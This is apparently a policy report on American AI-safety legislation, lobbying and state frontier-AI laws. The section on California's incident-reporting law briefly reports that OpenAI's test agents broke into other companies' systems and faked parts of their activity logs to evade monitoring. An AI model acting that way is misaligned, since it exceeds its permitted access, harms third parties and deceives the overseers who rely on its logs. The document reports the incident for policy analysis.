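| Sanders–Casar ban (S. 5493 and H.R. 10538) | Superintelligence, and other systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | Never build superintelligence; pause work on the other systems until federal rules exist, then get approval before deployment |
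| Frontier Act (Obernolte and Trahan) | AI developers, with duties that depend on revenue and resources | Undergo audits and risk assessments |
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu and Moran) | Developers of advanced AI systems | Keep a way to suspend a system or shut it down, including by cutting off its users |

The threshold is 10²⁵ arithmetic operations used to train a model. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about twice that, so the pause would cover nearly every frontier model since 2023.

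Sanders and Casar define superintelligence as AI that exceeds human cognitive ability or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The second test resembles the one in ControlAI's British draft. The first would require a court to compare a machine's intelligence with a person's, a problem the British draft avoids. The sponsors may have narrowed the first test before introducing the bill. WLRN quotes a summary from early September that covered systems able to "match or exceed" human performance, which would have banned AI at roughly human level.

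A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would write the rules and review models. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison, which Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* (2026) compares with the penalty for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The Frontier Act would work through the Commerce Department, where a new under secretary for AI security could license independent organisations to assess companies, and the commerce secretary could halt development in an emergency. The Kill Switch Act's force would depend on the penalty for a company whose switch fails, and WLRN's summary doesn't mention one.

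Employees of AI companies endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill as individuals. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that nobody should gamble on it. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, thinks the current path will most likely lead to an existential catastrophe. The bill is close to what the Future of Life Institute wants, although the institute would not make the prohibition permanent.

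WLRN names no outside group behind either House bill. OpenAI's request for mandatory national rules is closer to the Frontier Act than to a ban, but it isn't an endorsement of the act. Obernolte and Trahan had started with a much broader draft law on AI. The 269-page draft, which they released in June, would also have pre-empted state rules for three years, according to the law firm Mintz (2026).

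A fourth proposal may have a better chance of passing than any of these. The Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar has been working with two senior Republicans, John Thune and Ted Cruz, on a bill aimed at catastrophic risks such as AI-enabled nuclear or biological attacks. The bill would require developers to test their models with government experts. The senators had not published its text by mid-September.

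### A ban first, or audits first

ControlAI argues, as it does in Britain, that only lawmakers who understand the risk of extinction will insist on a ban rather than accept half-measures. Miotti and colleagues cite the environmental movement as a warning. They say it welcomed anyone who felt warmly about nature and ended up opposing nuclear power and carbon capture, which could have helped with climate change.

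Supporters of narrower laws accept that audits and incident reports can't permanently stop a determined developer. They argue that such rules would prevent careless or accidental harm in the next few years, and that Congress might pass them.

80,000 Hours falls between the two positions. It thinks some measures, such as making companies protect their models from Chinese theft, could win 70 to 90 votes in the Senate. It also sees signs of broad support for incident reporting, whistleblower protection and kill switches. But it considers these measures inadequate, because developers need a slowdown while AI is around human level to check whether their systems are safe. It expects Congress to force a slowdown only after another shock at least as alarming as the Hugging Face breach, and it predicts that the public demand will then be "ban superintelligence". It therefore wants advocates to draft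 good laws now, while they have time to think.

The two camps disagree mainly about whether a modest law would make a stronger one more or less likely. An audit law could create an agency with the staff and evidence to enforce a ban later. It could also let members tell voters they had dealt with AI. Congress has never passed a law overseeing frontier models, so no federal example can settle the question.

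Campaigners have been more flexible in practice than this argument suggests. ControlAI helped with NC12, the British amendment on emergency shutdowns, which did not include a ban. PauseAI's volunteers asked congressional offices to back both a treaty and the AI Risk Evaluation Act. Asking for both seems sensible, since a member can sponsor a ban and still vote for audits. But it takes more meeting time, and an aide with half an hour may remember only the easier request.

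### Company lobbying and the 2026 midterms

Miotti and colleagues expect a ban to meet less resistance than most political causes because "approximately no one wants to die from ASI". They contrast it with abortion and marijuana legalisation, and say American campaigns on those issues spent roughly $400m and $185m in 2024. But AI companies and investors have already spent heavily in a fight over much weaker rules.

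Some of that money came from people whose companies were asking for regulation. On 9 September, OpenAI announced its plan to lobby for mandatory safety requirements and contacted congressional offices to urge them to act, according to IAPP. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was a major donor to Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that wants light federal rules to override state laws. Super PACs are political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Brockman withdrew a further $25m donation in September, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

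The main rival network, Public First, favours stricter oversight. The table uses figures from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main backers | Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, and Greg Brockman | Anthropic, its chief executive Dario Amodei and other safety advocates |
| Spending | At least $54m | More than $63m |
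| Spent on the Alex Bores primary | $8m against him | $15m for him |
| Backed candidates who won | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

Win rates are weak evidence of either side's influence. Leading the Future supported many candidates in safe seats, who would probably have won without it. It did badly in closer races. It and a linked group spent between $4.1m and $4.8m, depending on the count, supporting the Republican senator Darline Graham, who lost in South Carolina, a state Donald Trump had carried by 18 points. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) quotes Public First calling the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation.

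A national swing to the Democrats helped Public First and two of its best-known winners, Scott Wiener, who wrote California's AI law, and Manny Rutinel, who worked on Colorado's. Several Republicans it supported through an affiliated committee lost, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. If Public First's money had decided these races, the candidates' party should have mattered less.

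Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, lost his June primary even though Public First spent almost twice as much on the race as the rival network. *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), summarising an analysis by The Intercept, puts the combined spending on him at $21.3m, or 42 per cent of what the two networks spent on all primaries. Only 5 per cent of direct spending by AI super PACs went to contested general elections. The Intercept's article, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), links the groups' change of tactics to a backlash in both parties.

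But a super PAC can influence Congress without winning elections. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, thinks Leading the Future wanted to frighten lawmakers out of supporting AI safety. A legislator who saw $8m spent against Bores might decide not to sponsor a bill, and nobody would record that as a victory for the industry. According to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026), Bores himself thinks the fight raised the issue's profile, and he now calls an alliance with the worst parts of the industry "kryptonite" for a campaign. Leading the Future still had $34m in cash shortly before the election and plans to spend again in 2028.

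The funding on the safety side also deserves scrutiny. Anthropic sells frontier AI, and it could afford a law that costs every developer the same more easily than a small competitor could. That doesn't make its warnings insincere, but a member of Congress who receives help from Public First is taking money from the industry they may have to regulate.

### The argument about China

Johnson warned in September that if Congress rushed to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China". Trump makes a similar case. Their argument is based on the assumptions that American rules would slow American companies but not Chinese ones, and that whoever builds the most powerful AI first will gain a lasting advantage.

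Sanders replies that the two countries can negotiate, as Ronald Reagan did with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev over nuclear weapons. ControlAI says superintelligence would threaten everyone, no matter who built it, so China has its own reasons to want a ban. 80,000 Hours adds that the Chinese government may already be stealing American models. If so, American companies that race ahead are partly helping China keep up, and Congress could reduce the danger by requiring them to secure their models first.

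Johnson's objection is strongest against the Sanders–Casar pause, which would start in the United States whether or not China agreed to anything. It is much weaker against the other bills, because a company that had to keep a working off switch or let an auditor inspect its tests would lose some time and money but could still develop new models.

### Polls and ballot measures

Voters of both parties seem more worried about AI than their leaders are. 80,000 Hours cites polling in which four in five Americans, including almost 80 per cent of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if the rules slow development. It also says 67 per cent think AI is advancing too quickly and 2 per cent too slowly. In NBC's November exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good.

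Such majorities haven't yet produced a law, partly because people can favour a policy without basing their vote on it. The Daily Caller News Foundation reports exit polling in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision. 80,000 Hours, which has an incentive to emphasise the issue, ranks AI only fourth or fifth among the causes of the backlash. Both could be right, since a voter with only one vote can still call several issues a major factor. A Republican legislator whose constituents dislike AI but care more about prices has little reason to defy the president over AI.

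Many voters are also angry about data centres, for reasons other than superintelligence. Americans voted on roughly 45 local measures about data centres in November, and about 33 restrictive ones passed. Landes says the main concerns were electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. In a poll by AP-NORC and the University of Chicago, 53 per cent were very or extremely concerned about AI's effects on the environment, up from 41 per cent a year earlier. A member of Congress could satisfy these voters by restricting data centres, a policy ControlAI refuses to campaign for.

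Campaigners might do better with local polls than national ones. In Butler and Nickerson's New Mexico trial, legislators who received poll results for their own districts were more likely to vote with local opinion. A member who sees only a national poll can assume that their own voters think differently.

### The votes needed in the new Congress

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. After the last Senate race, CBS News' *Peltola wins Alaska 2026 Senate election* (2026) reported 56 seats for Democrats, including independents who sit with them, and 44 for Republicans. In the House, CBS News' *2026 midterm election live updates as Democrats prepare to take Congress* (2026) projected 251 to 268 Democratic seats out of 435. *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* (Mesa, 2026) cites an Associated Press estimate of about 255.

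Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate because opponents can filibuster, or keep debate open so that the chamber never votes. If the president vetoes a bill, it becomes law only if two-thirds of those voting in each chamber then support it. The table's figures apply if every member votes and every Democrat is in favour.

| Hurdle | Votes needed | Republicans needed | Share of Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
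| Pass the House | 218 | 0 | 0% |
| End a Senate filibuster | 60 | 4 | 9% |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 22–39 | 13–21% |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 11 | 25% |

An AI bill looks able to overcome a filibuster. 80,000 Hours names Josh Hawley, John Kennedy and Marsha Blackburn as Republican senators who have led the push to act on AI. If all three supported it, the bill would need one more Republican vote. Cruz, who has called the danger "scary stuff", is an obvious candidate if the bill resembles the one he has discussed with Klobuchar.

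Overriding a veto would be much harder, because 11 Republican senators would have to vote against a president of their own party. The Sanders–Casar bill would probably also lose some Democrats. If six Democratic senators voted against it because of its pause or prison sentences, the sponsors would need ten Republicans to end a filibuster and 17, nearly two in five of them, to override a veto.

Trump might not veto every AI bill. He has previously said he favours kill switches, so the Lieu and Moran bill might become law with support from only four Republican senators. He has also said the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, which makes his earlier support hard to rely on. The sponsors of all these bills must introduce them again in January 2027, because bills lapse when a new Congress begins.

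Democrats can also act without overriding a veto. 80,000 Hours suggests adding AI measures, such as more money for the Commerce Department's testing centre, to the annual defence bill, which presidents are reluctant to veto. Senators can question and reject nominees for government posts that deal with AI. The new majority can also conduct investigations, as National Law Review's *2026 Midterm Election* (2026) notes, and Senator Ed Markey has already promised to send technology executives many subpoenas.

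Investigations need no Republican votes. 80,000 Hours wants companies to state under oath which models they are training, how much computing power they are using and whether they have withheld embarrassing safety results. An organisation that has already briefed a new committee chair's staff could supply questions like these, and only that office would need to agree. Before the election, House Democrats discussed setting up a select committee on AI.

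## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

Congress has never passed a law on frontier AI, but California did in September 2025, New York in December 2025 and Illinois in July 2026. In all three states, Democrats controlled both chambers and the governor's office, and there was no filibuster, so campaigners had to persuade fewer people than they do in Washington. Governors could still veto a bill, as California's did once.

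### SB 1047 and the 2024 veto

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. In California an outside group can sponsor a bill, which usually means it helps write the text and then lobbies for it. The sponsors of SB 1047 were Encode, the CAIS Action Fund and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic policy.

The bill covered models that cost more than $100m to train and used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, ten times the threshold in the Sanders–Casar ban. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, developers would have needed three things before training such a model: a safety protocol, protection against theft and a way to shut the whole system down. Before releasing it, they would have had to assess whether it could cause critical harm, such as mass deaths, and they could not have released it if that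 risk was unreasonable. An independent auditor would have checked their compliance, and a new state board would have updated the rules on which models the law covered.

If a model killed or injured someone, damaged or stole property, or put public safety at imminent risk, the developer could have faced a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or up to 30 per cent for a repeat offence. Since every covered model cost more than $100m, the maximum for a first offence would have been at least about $10m.

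Much of the industry opposed the bill because of the threat of liability. Zeff (2025), in *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers*, describes a fierce campaign by technology leaders, who warned that the bill would end America's AI boom. Meta, OpenAI and Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, opposed it. Mission Local reports that eight members of Congress from California wrote to the governor, Gavin Newsom, and called the bill's concerns "hypothetical". Elon Musk and the editorial board of the *Los Angeles Times* supported the bill. Recording Law's *California AI Laws and Regulation (2026)* overstates Anthropic's position by listing it as a supporter too. The company told Newsom only that the benefits of the amended bill probably outweighed its costs.

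The legislature passed the bill, and Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might turn out to be just as dangerous. His other main objection was that the bill applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not the model was used in a risky setting. He said he agreed that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe, but wanted rules based on evidence.

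The first reason is hard to reconcile with the law he signed a year later, which also leaves out small models. That law uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and reserves its heaviest duties for companies with more than $500m in revenue. He may have worried less about setting the threshold in the wrong place once the companies above it only had to publish documents. The lobbying is another possible explanation, but the veto message doesn't show how much it mattered.

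### The expert report and what SB 53 gave up

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts how the state should regulate frontier models. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, led the group. Their June 2025 report recommended that developers disclose how they manage risk and report incidents. It compared AI developers with tobacco companies, which knew that smoking caused lung cancer and concealed it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) summarises the approach as letting companies design their own safety practices while giving government the means to check their claims.

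Wiener's second bill, SB 53, put much of this into law. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on the risks of each new model when they release it. About every three months, they must also send the state a confidential summary of the risks from using their models internally. The law prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Unlike SB 1047, it doesn't ban the release of dangerous models.

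Encode sponsored this bill too, with Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project. Anthropic supported it. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, another industry body, opposed it, and three more trade groups said they would oppose it unless Wiener amended it. The committee lists the concessions that followed:

- Independent audits, due to start in 2030, disappeared.
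- The maximum penalty fell from $10m to $1m.
- The revenue at which a company counts as large rose from $100m to $500m.
- The attorney general lost the power to change which developers the law covers. The state's technology department can now only recommend changes to the legislature.
- Contractors lost their protection as whistleblowers.
- Companies no longer had to publish their assessments of models they use internally.

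The San Francisco Public Press reports that Wiener made or accepted further limits on whistleblower protections while bargaining with industry in the final weeks. The law now protects only employees in critical safety roles, which excludes thousands of other staff as well as freelancers and board members.

The same committee had approved an earlier, stronger version 10–0, so its members don't seem to have needed these concessions. Wiener was more likely trying to avoid a second veto. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his first veto.

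The result is close to the disclosure and incident reporting that Encode campaigns for. Wiener already wanted to regulate frontier AI, so the sponsors' help fits the theory of lobbying as a subsidy better than the theory of lobbying as persuasion. Newsom's own experts probably did more than any campaign to make the idea acceptable to him, although they might never have met if SB 1047 hadn't reached his desk.

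### How the duty to report incidents shrank

The late bargaining most clearly affected incident reporting. SB 1047 would have given developers 72 hours to tell the attorney general about any incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. These incidents included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested.

SB 53 began with a broad duty as well, but legislators narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. The San Francisco Public Press noted at the time that they had also weakened a requirement to report hacking. In the enacted law, a developer has 15 days to report any of four things to the Office of Emergency Services:

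1. Someone gains access to a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, and this leads to death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

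If a foreign government copied a frontier model's weights, the developer would not have to report it under the first category until somebody had been hurt, when the warning would be of little use.

The OpenAI breach of July 2026 was the first serious test of this definition. On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The first three categories did not apply, because nobody had died or been injured, nobody had stolen the weights and the damage was far below $1 billion.

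The fourth is less clear. According to Mission Local, the agents faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks like deceiving the developer to avoid monitoring. OpenAI was testing their ability to hack, and such a test is not obviously designed to provoke deception. If it wasn't, the answer would depend on whether the episode showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The law leaves that judgement first to the company, which has the most to lose from reporting the episode. The office told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

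Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the breach, and its definition does seem to fit better. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, argues that it would also have started mandatory audits and required companies to take more precautions against losing control. An auditor might have noticed that OpenAI's test environment was insecure, but might equally have missed the flaw, as OpenAI's own staff did. The case for SB 1047's stronger reporting duty is easier to make, because the state would probably have had a right to be told about the breach. Instead, the public learned the details from OpenAI and from outside investigators who had agreed not to examine whether the company's safeguards were adequate.

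### New York's RAISE Act

Alex Bores, the assemblyman whose congressional campaign later attracted a lot of super PAC money, wrote New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10m for a first violation and $30m for later ones. In September, the San Francisco Public Press wrote that, in contrast to SB 53, New York's bill had largely kept its stiff fines and also covered models derived from the most advanced ones.

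The governor, Kathy Hochul, then took months to sign the bill. By the time she did, in December, she and legislators had agreed to replace much of the text with language based on California's law. The agreement cut the maximum fines to $1m and $3m and removed the ban on releasing dangerous models. It kept New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is much shorter than California's, and created an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

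New York ended up with a law similar to California's. Wiener weakened his bill before the final votes, while Hochul negotiated changes after them. In both states, campaigners had to make concessions to get the governor's signature. MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, saw an advantage in the similarity, because matching rules in two large states might be harder for the federal government to override.

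### Illinois and annual audits

Illinois restored the audit requirement that California had given up. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. From 2028, large developers must pay an independent third party to audit them every year. Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* explains that the auditor will check whether the company complied with the law. The company must publish a redacted summary, while the attorney general and the state's emergency agency receive the full report, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*.

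TechNet, a trade group that had also wanted changes to SB 53, objected that private auditors would have to make highly subjective judgements. The concern is fair, because a company writes its own framework and can phrase its promises vaguely. An auditor can easily check whether a company ran a test it promised to run, but not whether it took "appropriate" precautions. Audits might also lead a company to promise less.

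Anthropic supported the Illinois bill and sent representatives to the signing, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). WTOP News also reports that New York requires only one independent audit, when a developer first becomes large enough for the law to apply.

Pritzker signed this law ten days before Hugging Face disclosed its intrusion, so the breach can't explain it. Legislators had earlier incidents in mind. The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, mentioned Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company had called too dangerous to release to the public, and an AI-assisted attack on a municipal water utility.

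The table compares the three laws with the bill that Newsom vetoed.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main companies covered | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations that cost over $100m to train | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties for those earning over $500m a year | Developers above 10²⁶ operations that earn over $500m a year | As in California |
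| Main duties | Safety protocol, shutdown capability, annual audit, no release if the risk is unreasonable | Published framework, risk reports, incident reports within 15 days | Published framework, incident reports within 72 hours | Published framework, risk reports, incident reports within 72 hours, annual audit |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
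| Maximum penalty | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m for later violations | Unconfirmed |
| Start | Never | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 for the ban on false statements; 1 January 2028 for most duties |

A large developer must have annual revenue of at least $500m, so a $1m fine is at most 0.2 per cent of that revenue. A company could decide that paying was cheaper than delaying a release. But the penalty applies to each violation, and public proof that a company had lied about its safety testing could lead to lost business and lawsuits that cost it far more.

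Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40 per cent of the American AI market, so withdrawing from them would be costly for a developer. They hope the states' laws will therefore set a national standard without Congress. This may already have happened for disclosure, since a framework that a developer publishes for California is available to everyone.

### Why OpenAI backed California's audit laws

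On 9 September 2026, Newsom signed two bills on AI auditing, SB 813 and AB 1405. AB 1405 requires the state to set up a register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may audit an AI system for compliance with Californian law. SB 813 creates a higher, optional grade of state-approved auditor called an independent verification organisation.

California's rules for AI auditors are fairly strict. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, auditors may not have a financial interest that could affect their judgement or review their own earlier work. They also may not assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for its subject at the company within the past 12 months. They must keep their reports for ten years.

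OpenAI announced its support for both laws on the day Newsom signed them, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). The company had opposed SB 1047 and SB 53. But Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026) reports that it had already asked the state to strengthen SB 53 after the Hugging Face breach.

OpenAI had good commercial reasons to support the audit laws. Audits under them are voluntary, but a developer that chooses one may find it easier to defend itself if sued over harm from its AI. OpenAI will also need an auditor under Illinois law by 2028, and customers and courts should give more weight to a certificate from a state-approved auditor. It may also have wanted outside inspectors to vouch for it after its agents broke into other companies' systems that summer.

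Some evidence supports the charge that AI companies shape rules to suit themselves. Companies fought SB 1047, which could have stopped a model's release and penalised its developer for harm, and industry pressure then removed audits from SB 53. OpenAI came to support auditing in California in a form that leaves the decision to the developer. Later the same month, executives from OpenAI and other AI companies met Trump in Washington to endorse an approach that favours self-regulation over government oversight, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. People also move between government and industry. Cuéllar, who helped lead Newsom's expert group, now works at Anthropic.

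Supporters of working with the companies can reply that the bill most of the industry fought was vetoed, while bills backed by a leading developer became law. This is some evidence for their view, but SB 53 was also much weaker than the vetoed bill, so its success doesn't show what Anthropic's endorsement added. Newsom signed SB 53 despite OpenAI's resistance, so a bill can pass without the whole industry's support. OpenAI didn't publicly support the audit laws until the day they were signed, which was probably too late to have made their passage possible, although it could have supported them privately before then.

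Illinois is the best evidence for the more favourable view. Anthropic backed compulsory annual audits there while TechNet objected to them, so a company's support doesn't always mean that a bill requires nothing of it. Anthropic may still gain if audits cost its less careful rivals more than they cost Anthropic. Company support seems to have helped the more moderate bills by giving governors an answer to the claim that regulation would destroy the industry. Campaigners can learn little from it about whether a bill is strong enough, so they have to look at what the companies asked legislators to remove.

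The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected even to an optional audit scheme. It opposed both audit laws because it feared that California's standards would clash with national and international ones still being prepared.

The laws may also grow stricter. On 18 September Newsom issued an executive order that brought some of their deadlines forward by about a year. According to Mondaq, the order also raises the possibility of placing approved auditors inside frontier AI companies and developing a "kill switch" that the government could verify. Wiener said in February that compulsory audits might return under California's next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). A registry of qualified auditors would make such a law much easier to implement.

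### Federal attempts to override state laws

Opponents have also tried to override these laws at the federal level. In 2025, Republicans in Congress put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a large budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

The Trump administration then tried to act without Congress. On 11 December 2025, the president signed an order creating a task force in the Justice Department whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. The Federal Communications Commission had asked in September whether it could override state laws itself, and 24 attorneys general objected (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into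 State AI Preemption*, 2025). In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement saying that federal regulatory schemes override state laws that conflict with them.

None of these steps is a statute. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argues in Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) that neither a president nor an agency can abolish a state law on its own. He is right that the order cancelled no state laws. The administration can still ask a court to strike down a state law on constitutional grounds, and no court had ruled on these arguments by the end of November 2026.

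Threats can still work without a court ruling. In Utah, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator, proposed a law much like SB 53, and it cleared a House committee without dissent. On 12 February 2026, the White House wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that it considered the bill "unfixable", and the bill died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia later unseated a Republican senator with 69.5 per cent of the primary vote, so opposing the White House on this subject doesn't seem to have hurt him with Republican voters. Colorado had a broader law on AI in decisions such as hiring and lending. After the Justice Department and Musk's company xAI sued, the state replaced it in May with a weaker version before any judge had ruled.

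Congress returned to preemption in June. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covers a House draft from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that would have frozen state AI laws for three years. Within two weeks, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states had signed a letter against the freeze. In July the two members introduced a narrower bill, the Frontier Act, which would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. Those are the main subjects of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, and the bill's effect on these laws could depend largely on whether a court thought that "new" spared laws already in force.

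On 19 November, after the Democrats won both chambers, Trahan published an outline that changes this to a federal floor, under which states could keep stricter rules but not weaker ones. If Congress required incident reports within 72 hours but no audits, the federal deadline would replace California's 15-day one, and Illinois would keep its annual audits. Someone would still have to decide which law was stricter if, for example, one required quicker reports and the other covered more types of incident.

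*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not accepted the change by 1 December and that Trahan may go ahead without him. Like any other AI bill in the new Congress, the bill would still face a Senate filibuster and a possible veto, and all three state laws stand for now.

Industry's case for a single national rule is stronger than its worst arguments suggest. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, as saying that conflicting definitions and duties cost small companies the most. This is persuasive for laws on chatbots or age checks, which affect thousands of businesses. It is much less persuasive for frontier safety laws, because their heaviest duties fall on a handful of companies with over $500m in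 revenue, and the three states largely copied their rules from one another. The association also claims that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but most of that is extra tax revenue that its own economist expects from faster adoption of AI.

In reply to Schruers, Fiefia proposed a compromise in which Congress would handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and states would stay in charge of matters such as fraud and children's safety. This would put Congress in charge of frontier AI, which it has not yet regulated. If Congress pre-empted the states before writing strong rules of its own, campaigners would lose the only binding American laws they have helped to win.

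### Enforcement so far

There is no public record of a penalty under SB 53. The law is new, and the state was slow to set up incident reporting. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* noted in February 2026 that the Office of Emergency Services had not released its official reporting system, although companies could use a contact address. At the August hearing, the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". The office's first annual summary of incidents is due at the start of 2027.

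California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into the Hugging Face breach and then subpoenaed OpenAI for information. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of a wider inquiry into OpenAI's security incidents. Other states' attorneys general had demanded answers from the company in August, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

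On 16 November, Bonta sued OpenAI. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he alleges that OpenAI failed to secure and monitor its tests, and that this failure created a public nuisance and broke the state's Unfair Competition Law. He called the breach one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

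Both of Bonta's legal claims rest on general law that doesn't depend on SB 53, and neither CBS News nor Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* mentions a claim under SB 53. This is awkward for those who campaigned for the bill. Bonta might add such a claim later, because he alleges that OpenAI assured the public its tests ran under strict controls, which resembles the false statements the statute forbids.

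He is asking for $2,500 per violation. Even if the court counted each of the roughly 700 agents that joined the attack as a separate violation, the total would be only $1.75m. More importantly, he is also asking for an order forcing OpenAI to monitor its models and test them in secure environments. If he wins that order, a court will have imposed the kind of safety duty that Newsom vetoed in 2024, though only on OpenAI and only after the damage was done.

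## Earlier campaigns for climate law and weapons treaties

The American state laws are too new to show whether a campaign's victory lasts, but older campaigns on other subjects give some idea. One campaign won a British climate law that only three MPs opposed. Three others sought weapons treaties. The landmine treaty changed what many armies do, but no nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons, and 13 years of campaigning have not yet produced a treaty on autonomous weapons.

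### The Big Ask

Friends of the Earth started the Big Ask campaign because its staff thought the British government set climate targets badly. *Friends of the Earth as a Policy Entrepreneur* (Carter and Childs, 2018) dates the idea to late 2004, when Labour looked likely to miss its target of cutting carbon dioxide emissions by 20 per cent by 2010. Bryony Worthington, the group's climate campaigner, thought the target would be pointless even if ministers hit it, because only the final year counted.

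Suppose a country emits 100 units a year and promises to reach 80 within ten years. If it cuts two units every year, it emits 890 units over the decade. If it does nothing for nine years and then cuts 20 at once, it meets the same target but emits 980. Worthington wanted Parliament to set legally binding budgets for total emissions over several years, so that a government that delayed cuts would use up more of its budget.

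The campaign turned this into a demand for a law cutting emissions by 3 per cent every year. Friends of the Earth's *History of the Big Ask* equates that with an 80 per cent cut by 2050, although compounding over 45 years gives about 75 per cent. The group deliberately didn't say how to make the cuts. It also avoided opposing nuclear power, which would have lost it allies. In April 2005 three well-known MPs, one from each main party, presented its draft bill. The campaigners never expected to pass the draft themselves. They had backed Private Member's Bills on home energy and road traffic with less success, and this time they wanted the government to adopt the idea.

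The public launch followed in May, with Thom Yorke of the band Radiohead, and supporters in Parliament tabled early day motion 178. An early day motion is a short text that an MP proposes for debate on an unspecified "early day", though almost none are debated. Other MPs add their names, so it works as a petition within the Commons. Ministers don't normally sign. Much like ControlAI's campaign statement, it has no legal force, and MPs risk little by signing it.

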